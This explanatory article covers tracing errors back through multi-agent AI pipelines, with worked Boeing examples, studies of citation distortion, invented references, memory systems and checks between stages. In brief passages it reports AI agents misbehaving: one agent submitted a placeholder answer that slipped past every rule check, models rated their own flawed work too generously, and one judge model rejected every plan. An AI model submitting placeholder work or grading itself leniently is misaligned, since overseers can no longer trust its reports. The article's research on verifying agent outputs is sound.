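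Tokengeist traces a claim back through earlier turns by repeating a search. It scores every earlier sentence by its influence on the claim, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and keeps up to three turns. It then searches for what influenced each of those turns. From a tool result, it goes to the call that requested the result, then to the source of the call's arguments. Each branch of the search ends at a user or system message, or after eight levels.

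The tests used two sets of conversations, four small open models and two ways of reading attention. On the longer conversations, one-pass searches found an average of 18 percent of the original sources, and repeated searches found 87 percent. Most of the improvement comes from repeating the search. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a simple measure of text similarity, repetition still raised the share of sources found on the longer conversations from 40 to 77 percent, although this version connected the turns much less accurately.

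Tokengeist can use a small open model to read the transcript, so it works without access to the model that wrote the text, including for agents that run on closed commercial models. In runs where every step receives the whole history, it could also supply the links that VeriTrail takes from the run record.

The output shows what a claim is based on, but not which step is wrong. If the lodging agent's note led back to the search result, a person would still have to compare the two to find the mistake. The tests used conversations that averaged 17 and 27 turns, and none involved several agents. Language models generated the reference graphs, and the researchers reviewed only a sample, so the scores measure agreement with those graphs, not with what actually caused the text.

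### What small models detect but don't report

A model may miss the origin because it can't recognize the error, or because it recognizes the error but fails to use that in its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for the second problem in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading, at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish origins from other steps using only those numbers.

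The probes found the origin far more often than the models named it when asked. The researchers also tried to close this gap by changing the models' internal processing. Transformer models spread their attention over many units called heads. Some heads attended mostly to the true origin just before the model answered, while others had the most influence on the answer. In a technique called grafting, the researchers chose a step by a vote among the first kind of heads and then strengthened that step's signal in the second kind.

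| Method | Origins found, short runs | Origins found, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

Each range covers the seven models. Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of runs. So at least part of the failure in these small models seems to occur after they detect the relevant step, when they have to report its number.

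Zheng and colleagues may overstate this result when they describe it as models knowing the answer but not saying it. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labelled examples, so they could have picked up patterns such as which agents tend to err or how origins are worded. RecordRoute, which ranks steps from their wording alone, shows that such patterns can be useful. The probe study doesn't include a classifier trained on position and wording, which would have been a helpful comparison. It also provides little evidence about frontier models, whose activations the researchers couldn't inspect. Opus 5 found more origins by prompting alone than any of the probes did.

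### From a guess to a confirmed origin

In long runs, the step RCTA identifies as the origin is wrong about three times in four with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than two times in three with the best model tested. It is therefore more useful as the first of several steps to inspect than as the one to repair.

The list improves when it draws on several methods, because they find different origins. On the 200 LongRCA runs, RCTA alone was right in 54 to 63 runs with each of the four higher-scoring models. When the answers of the five other methods with the same model were added, at least one answer was right in 81 to 103 runs. With all six methods and all four models, at least one was right in 144 runs. Nobody knows in advance which answer is right, but reading six suggested steps takes much less time than reading 160. Repeating one method can also add a candidate. In a test on 30 runs, any two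 RCTA attempts named the same step only 50 to 57 percent of the time.

It usually makes sense to identify the responsible role before looking for the exact step. On the full LongRCA collection, RCTA named the right role in 51 percent of runs, about twice as often as it named the right step. A reader can start with the named role's instructions, tool calls and outputs, but shouldn't rule out the rest of the run, because RCTA named the wrong role in about half of the runs.

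Role scores also need a baseline. Always naming the role most often at fault in each LongRCA source would be right 40 percent of the time, more often than any of the five other methods. In one source with only two roles, RCTA scored the same as this rule. Asking a model to name the responsible agent first doesn't reliably lead it to the faulty step. In Zheng and colleagues' 14 comparisons on small models, this prompt gave the highest agent accuracy in eight but the highest step accuracy in only three.

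Tool calls are worth checking separately because models are poor at spotting errors in them. A person or a program can list the calls the task required, then look for missing calls, wrong arguments and results the agent misread.

The reader confirms a candidate step by comparing it with its inputs, as in a trace by hand. If the candidate is a missing action, the reader checks whether an instruction asked for it. The reader can then re-run the agent to test whether the error caused the failure. If no candidate passes, the reader has to go through the record itself. In 56 of the 200 LongRCA runs, no combination of the six methods and four models identified the right step.

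## Following an error into sources and memory, and repairing what was built on it

A trace sometimes ends at a step that did nothing wrong. As an invented extension of the Boeing example, suppose the researcher step had also saved "cost of goods sold: $71.2 billion" to the pipeline's long-term memory, and a second run retrieved the entry three months later for a report comparing aircraft makers. Every step of the second run copies the figure correctly. The run's record goes back only as far as the memory entry, so whoever is tracing the error has to continue outside the run.

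The same thing happens when the first step copies a misprint from a web page or an outdated figure from an internal document. VeriTrail treats the source as correct, so it can't detect such errors. Every round of the trace would end in "fully supported", and a better model wouldn't help, because the source supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that research on attribution usually treats each source as given, so it generally has the same limit.

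Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes a test of this weakness. In early 2024, a research team published two blog posts and two preprints (studies posted without peer review) about "bixonimania", a disease they had made up. The lead author's invented name translates as "lying loser", but chatbots still began to describe the disease as real. A pipeline that cited those preprints could have passed every comparison with its sources.

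### Following a published claim to its evidence

A run record can't show where a website got its figure. Someone has to follow the published claim from work to work:

1. Check that the cited work exists. Try its link or DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), then search the web for it, then look in the journal's own archive. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe this order of checks in an investigation for *Nature*. If a link is dead, look for a saved copy in a web archive, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* uses to separate pages that have disappeared from pages that never existed.
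2. Find the passage that makes the claim and compare the wording. "May" sometimes becomes "does" on the way.
3. Decide whether the work contains evidence, such as measurements or accounts, or only cites another work. If it only cites one, open that work and start again.
4. Look for the earliest dated appearance of the claim, including in works that nobody cites. Exact figures and odd wording are good search terms because they are unlikely to recur by chance.
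5. Search separately for work that contradicts the claim. Supporters may never cite it, so the citations may not lead there.
6. Group the sources by the evidence they rest on and count the groups.

Boeing's filing is the primary evidence for its costs. If ten finance websites gave $71.2 billion but had all bought the figure from one data vendor, they would count as one source, and the filing would contradict it.

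Some citation chains can't be traced to any evidence. *Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications* mapped the citations behind claims about how often physicians die by suicide and could not identify any primary source. Every chain ended at a claim without a citation, a work that didn't appear to contain the claim, or a work the researchers couldn't access. Such a claim may still be true, but a pipeline shouldn't store it as an established fact.

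Long chains are also fragile. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2 percent of the cited articles didn't support the claim at all. Another 11.1 percent were open to other interpretations, including the opposite one. If each link had an independent 7.2 percent chance of failing, only 69 percent of five-link chains would have no failed links.

### One medical belief and its 675 citations

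Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind a single medical belief. Many papers said that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced by muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures them.

Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the English-language papers in PubMed, an index of medical research, up to October 2007 and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. He collected every statement about the belief in those papers and the 675 citations given for them. A second investigator checked this work for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data.

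Four papers with original data supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these data. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Grouped by evidence, the four papers therefore count as about three sets of data.

Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of the patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

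Readers could easily have missed how narrow the evidence was, because the literature around it grew so quickly. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If a review cites four data papers and ten later papers cite the review, they create forty new paths to the data without adding any data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, and supportive paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Of all paths, 63 percent passed through one review, and 95 percent passed through at least one of four reviews by the same research group.

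The wording also changed between papers. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits do come before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim, and nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that did not address it. Another paper had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and over ten years those citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

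Greenberg also simulated a literature in which every supportive statement cited the critical papers as well. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the network's authorities, the papers that a search engine's ranking method would put first. An AI system that ranks sources by citations could therefore reproduce the bias even if it reads each paper correctly.

The study didn't test whether the belief was true, and a single belief can't show how common the pattern is. The pattern isn't unique, though. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same method applied to 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Those studies cited each other heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

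### A reference to a paper that nobody wrote

In December 2025, the education researcher and journal editor Ben Williamson came across a manuscript that cited a nonexistent 2021 paper attributed to Williamson, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), Williamson describes searching for it online and finding a reference to a second version, also nonexistent, with the same title, an added co-author, a later date and a different journal.

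In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay, a librarian, found that the false reference already had 43 citations in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it can create a record for the missing work and count citations to it. People who find the record may assume that the paper exists and cite it too. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the paper. It answered that the paper was real and linked to a web page from a journal that had cited the false reference.

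It isn't clear whether a person or a model first made up the reference. Tay found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but their quality was so poor that the dates may be wrong. The first appearance also may not be the source of all the others. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes an analysis of the same reference, which found that models combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Two writers could therefore have received the same false reference from a model without copying each other. They still wouldn't be independent sources, because neither had seen an actual paper.

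The origin is clearer in a case from Naddaf and Quill's investigation. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that a dental journal had cited one of his papers. The reference resembled a 2021 preprint, but it named *Nature* as the journal and had a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said the error came from a language model's suggestion and had slipped in during drafting. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected the reference in March.

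Such references are now common enough to matter for any pipeline that reads research. Naddaf and Quill report that an automatic tool screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s news team then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed to point to a publication that doesn't exist. If 65 in every 4,000 or so publications have this problem, it affects more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications. The true number may be higher, because the team checked only the top 100 and the sample came from five large publishers. Automatic screening also raises false alarms. The references in 22 of the 100 publications turned out to be genuine.

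A pipeline can avoid adding invented references. In a design that Tay describes, the program gives every retrieved passage an identifier, and the model cites passages only by identifier. The program then checks that each identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes a title or journal name, so it can't invent one, but it can still cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't say.

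### How memory turns a guess into a fact

Long-term memory lets an agent use information from earlier conversations or runs. Typically, a model picks out what seems worth keeping and saves it as short notes. When a later question resembles a note, the program adds the note to the model's input.

Attribution often disappears when the model writes the note. "The assistant estimated costs at about $71 billion" may become "Costs were $71 billion", and nothing in the note tells a later run that the figure began as a guess. A memory system can make this kind of change in one step, whereas it took years of citations in the literature on β amyloid.

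Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the search more closely. Summarizing can also delete the date or identifier needed to check the summary.

An AI system with memory can extract notes from a conversation, update them, retrieve the ones relevant to a question and give them to a model that answers it. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, so Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested extraction, updating and answering separately.

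They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, 3,467 questions, and a list of nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should store. The conversations also contained distractors, which are false statements that the assistant makes and the user doesn't confirm. In one example, the assistant misremembers the user's supportive friends as Linda and Mark. The user thanks the assistant and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark.

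The table gives the results for the shorter set of conversations as percentages. Zep doesn't let testers see the notes from a single conversation, so it has no extraction scores.

| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of stored notes | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74 | 60 | 45 | 62 | 37 | 67 | 15 |
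| Zep | – | – | – | 47 | 52 | 55 | 22 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43 | 62 | 56 | 25 | 75 | 55 | 19 |
| Supermemory | 42 | 61 | 52 | 16 | 82 | 54 | 22 |
| Mem0 | 43 | 61 | 57 | 26 | 74 | 53 | 19 |
| Memobase | 15 | 32 | 81 | 5 | 94 | 35 | 30 |

Systems that stored more of the right facts also stored more distractors. MemOS stored the most facts and answered the most questions correctly, but it also saved 55 percent of the assistant's unconfirmed statements. Adding irrelevant conversation to lengthen the histories raised that share to 71 percent. A system could get a perfect distractor score by storing nothing, and Memobase, which left out most distractors, also left out most of the facts.

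Notes that matched the list of facts were 86 to 92 percent accurate, far above the accuracy of all stored notes. The errors are therefore concentrated in the extra material that the systems stored. Storing less of it, or labelling the assistant's statements separately from the user's, would probably prevent many of these errors.

Almost all failed updates were omissions. Some of these would leave an old value in place, where it would later be retrieved as if it were current. In many others, according to the researchers, the system had never stored the old value, so it had nothing to update.

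The researchers conclude that errors in extraction and updating carry over into answers. The table fits that conclusion, but a comparison of six systems is weak evidence of cause. A more direct test would be to correct each system's memory and ask the same questions again. The scores also depend on GPT-4o, which wrote the answers and judged the results. Newer models might do better at either job.

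Keeping the original observations makes a stored conclusion easier to check. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system for agents that work with text and images. The system stores each observation separately, and when it infers that something has changed, such as a product's price, it links that conclusion to the observations behind it. The agent can then reopen the original text or image. Average performance on three benchmarks was 8 to 10 percent higher than with the strongest alternative. However, the benchmarks measured how well agents answered questions, so the results are only indirect evidence that such links help people find and correct false memories.

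### Listing everything that used the wrong figure

If a gate catches an error during a run, it can pass the correction to the next stage. Once the run has finished, someone has to find everything that used the error. The search follows the links of a backward trace in the other direction. It starts with the wrong text and lists every text generated with it as input, then repeats this for each text on the list until there are no more to add. It should include other runs that used the same source or memory entry, as well as actions such as emails and orders. A text search for a wrong figure can find copies that the record doesn't cover, such as one in a slide deck.

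This list will be too long, because a step can receive a figure without using it. For each item, the reviewer has to check whether the wrong figure influenced it. Any claim that was influenced needs review and can stay only if it has other support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates influence from support and notes that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

A claim can stay if there is enough evidence to support it without the wrong figure. "Boeing's costs exceeded $60 billion" can stay because the filing's $63.1 billion supports it. The growth rate can't stay because it depends on costs for both years, and one of them was wrong.

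For the two Boeing reports, the list might look like this. The last three items belong to the invented extension.

| Item | How it used $71.2 billion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | State the figure | Replace it with $63.1 billion and cite the line in the filing |
| "Costs rose 8.3 percent" | Calculated from it | Look up last year's cost and recalculate |
| "Significant cost headwinds" | Interprets the rise | Remove |
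| Supply chain disruptions as the cause | Explains the rise | Remove, but keep any separate statement about disruptions that the filing supports |
| Reviewer's approval | Covers the old text | Withdraw it and review the new text against the filing |
| Memory entry | Copies the figure | Replace it and link it to the filing |
| Gross profit in the second report | Subtracts it from revenue | Recalculate; the old result is $8.1 billion too low |
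| Email with the first report to a client | Contains the old text | Send a correction |

Each item should be repaired only after all its inputs are correct. The growth rate can't be recalculated until the analyst step has taken last year's cost from a filing. The analyst step shouldn't use the $65.7 billion implied by the original figures, because that amount depends on the wrong figure and a growth rate that nobody has checked. The writer step can describe the trend only after the new growth rate is ready.

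In a four-step pipeline, correcting the researcher's notes and rerunning every later step may be simpler. This catches dependencies that a reviewer might overlook, but a model may change sentences that were right, so someone has to check the whole report again. Repairing only the affected items makes more sense when the report is long or people have already edited it. Neither method can recall an email already sent, and a rerun might send a second one unless the team turns that action off.

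### Keeping the error from coming back

Deleting the incorrect entry isn't enough, because the figure can return from a copy or from the source that produced it. Ding and colleagues observe that deletion in memory systems often only stops an entry from appearing in searches, while summaries made from it survive. Their survey also found more research on revising an entry than on passing the revision on to whatever depends on it, and the ability to restore an earlier state was rarest.

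A correction record should therefore keep the old value, marked as withdrawn, next to the new one. For Boeing, it would list $63.1 billion as the replacement for $71.2 billion in cost of goods sold, along with the year, the line in the filing, the date of the correction and the repaired items. If a later run finds $71.2 billion on a website or in an old report, the program can identify it as a known error. The record needs the year because the same number could be correct for a different year.

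The record should also state the cause. If the extraction tool misread the table, it will do so again the next time someone processes the filing, so the team has to fix the tool as well. If the error came from an outside publication, the team can report it to the publisher but should store its own correction without waiting for a reply.

Finally, the team should confirm that the correction took effect. Even the best memory system in the *HaluMem* tests missed more than a third of updates, so the team can't assume that telling the system the new figure replaced the old one. Asking the system for Boeing's costs in several wordings would show whether it still returns $71.2 billion.

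## Building a check between stages and choosing the checker

A gate after the researcher step would have made most of the repairs to the two Boeing reports unnecessary. Such a gate can be a very short program. Deciding what it should compare, and who or what should do the comparing, is harder.

### The parts of a gate

A gate tests one object, such as the researcher's list of figures, against a condition with a yes-or-no answer. The condition has to be specific enough to test, such as "each figure equals the number in the filing's row for the same item, year and unit" rather than "the figures are accurate." The checker also needs evidence from outside the stage under review, which the Boeing reviewer step lacked.

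The check's verdict has to be binding, so the program that runs the pipeline should enforce it. If a reviewer's comments go back to the writer step as suggestions, the verdict isn't binding. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposed design for agents, makes a binding verdict one of four requirements for a check. The others are that a separate component gives the verdict, that each check covers only one level of the task (a single step, the plan or the final answer), and that the number of retries is limited.

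The right response to a rejection depends on the fault. If the stage misread a row, it can try again with the reason for the rejection. If the program can compute the right value, such as a growth rate, it can correct the output itself. If the stage's inputs were wrong, another attempt will repeat the error, so the work has to go back to an earlier stage. When the retries run out, the pipeline should decline to answer rather than pass on its best failed attempt, and it should report which check failed and on what evidence.

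The retry limit saves money and also reduces the number of chances a wrong output has to get past the check. A model that receives the reason for a rejection may satisfy the condition without fixing the fault, for example by deleting the disputed figure, so a gate should also test that the required items are still there.

### Conditions for the Boeing handoffs

The conditions below would suit the Boeing pipeline. They assume that the researcher step must quote the filing's row next to each figure.

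| Handoff | Condition | Evidence | Checker | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | The quoted row is in the filing, and its number, year and unit match the claim | Filing | Rule | Researcher step retries twice, then a person looks |
| Researcher to analyst | The row covers the right item, such as cost of goods sold and not total costs | Filing page with its headings | Model judge | Same |
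| Analyst to writer | Recalculating the growth rate gives the same result | Accepted figures for both years | Rule | Program substitutes its own result; a missing figure goes back to the researcher step |
| Writer to reviewer | Every number is on the accepted list, and "rose" or "fell" matches the sign of the change | Accepted figures | Rule | Writer step retries |
| Writer to reviewer | The filing presents each stated cause as a cause | Relevant passages of the filing | Model judge | Writer step removes the cause or cites a passage |
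| Reviewer to reader | Every claim has an accepted verdict, and the text hasn't changed since | Stored verdicts and text fingerprint | Rule | Publication stops and a person decides |

The rule at the first handoff would have stopped the error, because the researcher step would have had to quote either a row showing $63.1 billion beside its claim of $71.2 billion or a row that isn't in the filing. The recalculation at the second handoff would have missed the error, since 8.3 percent follows correctly from the wrong figure, so that check is useful only if an earlier check has accepted its inputs.

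The rule also needs to read the filing independently of the extraction tool. If the rule searches the text that tool produced, any misreading will appear in both the claim and the evidence. A second extraction tool would help. Large US companies also file their accounts as tagged data, which a program can read without interpreting a page layout.

### Rules, model judges and people

| Checker | Catches | Misses | Needs |
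|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Missing fields, wrong formats, numbers that don't match, bad arithmetic | Anything its condition doesn't express | Structured output and a reference to compare with |
| Model judge | Unsupported causes, changed meanings, evidence about the wrong subject | Errors that the judge would make too | The source, one narrow question, and labelled examples for measuring its error rates |
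| Person | Claims that depend on context or expert knowledge, and badly chosen conditions | Errors in plausible output, especially when tired or rushed | Time, few cases, and the evidence beside the claim |

It makes sense to run the rules first, since they take almost no compute and give the same result every time. The judge then checks only the outputs that pass the rules, and a person reviews only what neither can settle.

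Afoud and Wu tried the first two layers in a small pilot. They compared five versions of an agent, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, on five questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require several linked lookups. In 47 runs, the two versions without checks never answered and kept calling tools until they reached a limit. A version with rule-based checks and no planning stage answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Across all versions, nine rejections, eight by rules and one by a model judge, led to a different answer that then passed.

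This is weak evidence that rules help. The ten runs were two passes over the same five questions, and Afoud and Wu report that the second pass repeated the first exactly, so eight of ten amounts to four of five. The versions with checks also had loop controls, such as one that blocks a repeated tool call. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might explain the difference, because the unchecked agents typically failed by repeating a call.

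The eight-to-one count isn't a fair comparison either, because rules ran in three versions and always went first, while judges ran in only one. For both kinds of check, about a third of rejections led to a correction. No version gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot can't show whether either kind of check would stop one like the $71.2 billion figure.

One judge rejected every plan because the plan didn't guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan can do. A judge's condition must be one that good work can meet. Another judge caught an agent submitting a placeholder as its answer, which all seven rules had let through. Afoud and Wu then wrote a rule for it in three lines of code. They suggest running a judge while developing a pipeline, writing a rule for each error it keeps catching, and keeping the judge for questions of meaning. If a judge in the Boeing pipeline kept rejecting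 drafts that described a fall as a rise, the rule to write would be the comparison of signs in the table.

When rules run first, the judge may trust their results too much. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions to audit for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present (false assurances) or that an existing one was missing (false alarms). Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

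Instructions to be careful didn't reliably help. When notes gave false assurances, verifying each note in a separate call and then showing the judge the refuted ones raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. A second model gained half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. A simpler precaution is to leave the rules' approvals out of the judge's input. This would sacrifice little accuracy, since even true notes raised it by only about two points.

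### A chain in which every step passes

To answer one question in the VReAct pilot, an agent has to find the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born, the Italian navigator who explored its east coast for England, and finally that navigator's son. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. One version of the agent made a four-step plan and got these results:

| Step | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the region where Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Jalisco, Mexico (right) |
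| 2 | Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia (wrong) |
| 3 | Find who explored the east coast of the region in step 2's result | James Cook (wrong) |
| 4 | Find the navigator named in step 3's result | No answer before the limit |

The first three results passed every check. Each was non-empty, matched the type its own step asked for, came without a tool error, and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. But step 3 needed a region whose east coast it could search for, and step 2 had returned a person, Giovanni Battista Caviglia.

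A rule that compared the type step 2 produced with the type step 3 expected would have stopped the chain without a model call, but the pilot had no such check. Because the fault is in the plan, repeating step 3 would achieve nothing, so the rejection should trigger a new plan.

Matching types wouldn't catch every error. If step 2 had wrongly returned Australia, the types would have matched and James Cook would have been a sensible next result. Catching that error requires checking the assembled chain against the original question. In the Boeing pipeline, two figures can likewise each match the filing and still give a meaningless growth rate if one covers the whole company and the other a single division.

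### Writing the conditions along with the plan

A developer can write the conditions for checking outputs once if the pipeline is fixed, but an agent that plans each task afresh needs new ones every time. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VERIMAP, a system in which the planning model writes these conditions. The planner splits the task into subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and adds tests, either in Python or as plain-language instructions for a model judge. An output must pass every test. After three failed attempts, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan, with a default limit of five rounds.

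One VERIMAP example shows why the planner should also choose the evidence a check receives. The task was to find a value of x for which the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 fails for every a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2. Only x = 2 is an answer, because at x = −2 the numerator is also zero and the original equation holds for every a. A generic judge that received only the previous step's result accepted −2. VERIMAP's check also received the equation from the first step, and its Python test caught the mistake.

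Xu and colleagues compared planned checks with no checks in the same kind of system, and with a generic judge that used each subtask's instruction as its condition. GPT-4.1 made the plans and the smaller GPT-4o-mini carried them out. All values are percentages. The last two columns apply to the planned checks and appear to show shares of all tasks.

| Tasks | Right, no checks | Right, generic judge | Right, planned checks | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
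|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over several documents | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| Short programs | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| Harder programs | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| School mathematics | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 55.4 | 1.0 |

Planned checks raised accuracy most where the planner could test the output with code. For the harder programs, the planner wrote about 14 Python tests per task. Wrong programs passed on 72 percent of tasks with the generic judge and on 23 percent with these tests. The tests were also too strict, rejecting about half of the correct programs if the rates are shares of all tasks.

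For questions over documents, nearly all the tests were in plain language, and they did hardly better than the generic judge. When o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the planning models, the tests did worse by 10 and 14 points. The Boeing writer step produces this kind of text, so a planner's ability to write good tests for code is weak evidence of how well it could check that step.

A passing verdict is also weak evidence in some of these tasks. On the documents and both kinds of mathematics, more than nine in ten of the remaining wrong answers had passed. This is partly because answers that failed got another attempt, so the wrong answers that remained were mostly ones the tests couldn't detect. Much of the gain on Olympiad problems was also available without any checks, since a GPT-4.1 agent working alone got 40.8 percent right.

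### Checking an action before it takes effect

Some agents output actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and a wrong action may cause damage before any later stage can examine it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested rule-based checks that run just before the action. For computer commands, the checks covered whether the command followed the shell's grammar, the tool existed, and each option appeared in the tool's help text.

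On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the checks caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. A check typically took less than three milliseconds. The grammar and existence tests caught half of the invalid commands. The option test caught most of the rest but raised all the false alarms, because help texts are often incomplete. A pipeline can therefore block commands that fail the grammar or existence tests and treat a failed option test as only a warning.

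When the option test skipped one ambiguous class of options, false alarms fell to 7.0 percent with no loss in detection. Skipping that class could not have reduced detection, however, because it contained none of the planted errors.

File edits can fail less visibly. An agent might ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has gained a line since the agent read it. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made 99.1 percent of such edits corrupt the file. Edits that quoted the code they were meant to replace never corrupted the file when the program required an exact match and rejected ambiguous ones. A more flexible method that also rejected uncertain matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 percent of the edits whose surrounding code had changed, compared with 98 percent for a more permissive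 method.

Quoting the filing's row beside each Boeing figure follows the same principle. If the quotation no longer matches the filing, a reader can see the mismatch, whereas "row 12 of the cost table" may point to a different row in the next version.

These checks show only that an action is possible and unambiguous. A valid command can still delete the wrong folder, and a correctly placed edit can contain a logical mistake. Althoubi also planted the errors, and tried only 42 commands and nine edits from an actual model, all valid, so the detection rate for errors that agents make on their own could be quite different.

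### When a model checks its own work

The easiest checker to set up is the model that did the work, given one more instruction to review it. This often fails, even when the model can recognize the error.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The paper divided the model's correction rate for its own apparent errors by its rate for the user's, and called 1 minus that ratio the "blind spot". A model that corrects 80 percent of the user's errors but only 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average across 14 open models was 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct the errors.

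The models tested had no reasoning stage, and newer ones that reason at length probably have a smaller blind spot. The experiment also used planted errors. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. So hiding the authorship of natural errors helps a little, but the model still misses most of them because it would make the same mistake when reviewing.

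More capable models also rate their own recent work generously. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and actions, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. In a new conversation, ratings of code repairs separated good from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. In the original conversation, the score fell to between 0.89 and 0.92, mainly because bad repairs got higher ratings. The drop came from the code appearing as the model's own earlier turn. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself.

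A pipeline should therefore start the judge in a fresh session, which takes little effort but removes only part of the problem. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents, scripts and programs and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A fresh session found 27 percent of the errors, and a review in the original session found 28 percent. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better than that review's. It clearly outperformed a second review in the original session. An automatic matching rule decided which findings counted, so the true detection rates may be higher, but the results don't suggest that a fresh session alone makes a good checker.

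### When different models share a mistake

Even a checker from another company tends to share errors with the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so checkers may be becoming less independent as models improve.

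A panel of judges gives less protection than the same number of independent judges would if its members tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 have 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time. The full panel was at most 0.2 points better than its best member on any of three collections.

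These items came from a collection known for disagreement between human annotators, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings. But the pattern recurs elsewhere. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still beat every individual judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different, cheaper kind of judge made errors in the same places as language models, although unclear grading conventions could explain some of the overlap.

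How much does a less correlated judge help in practice? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies it to some illustrative rates.

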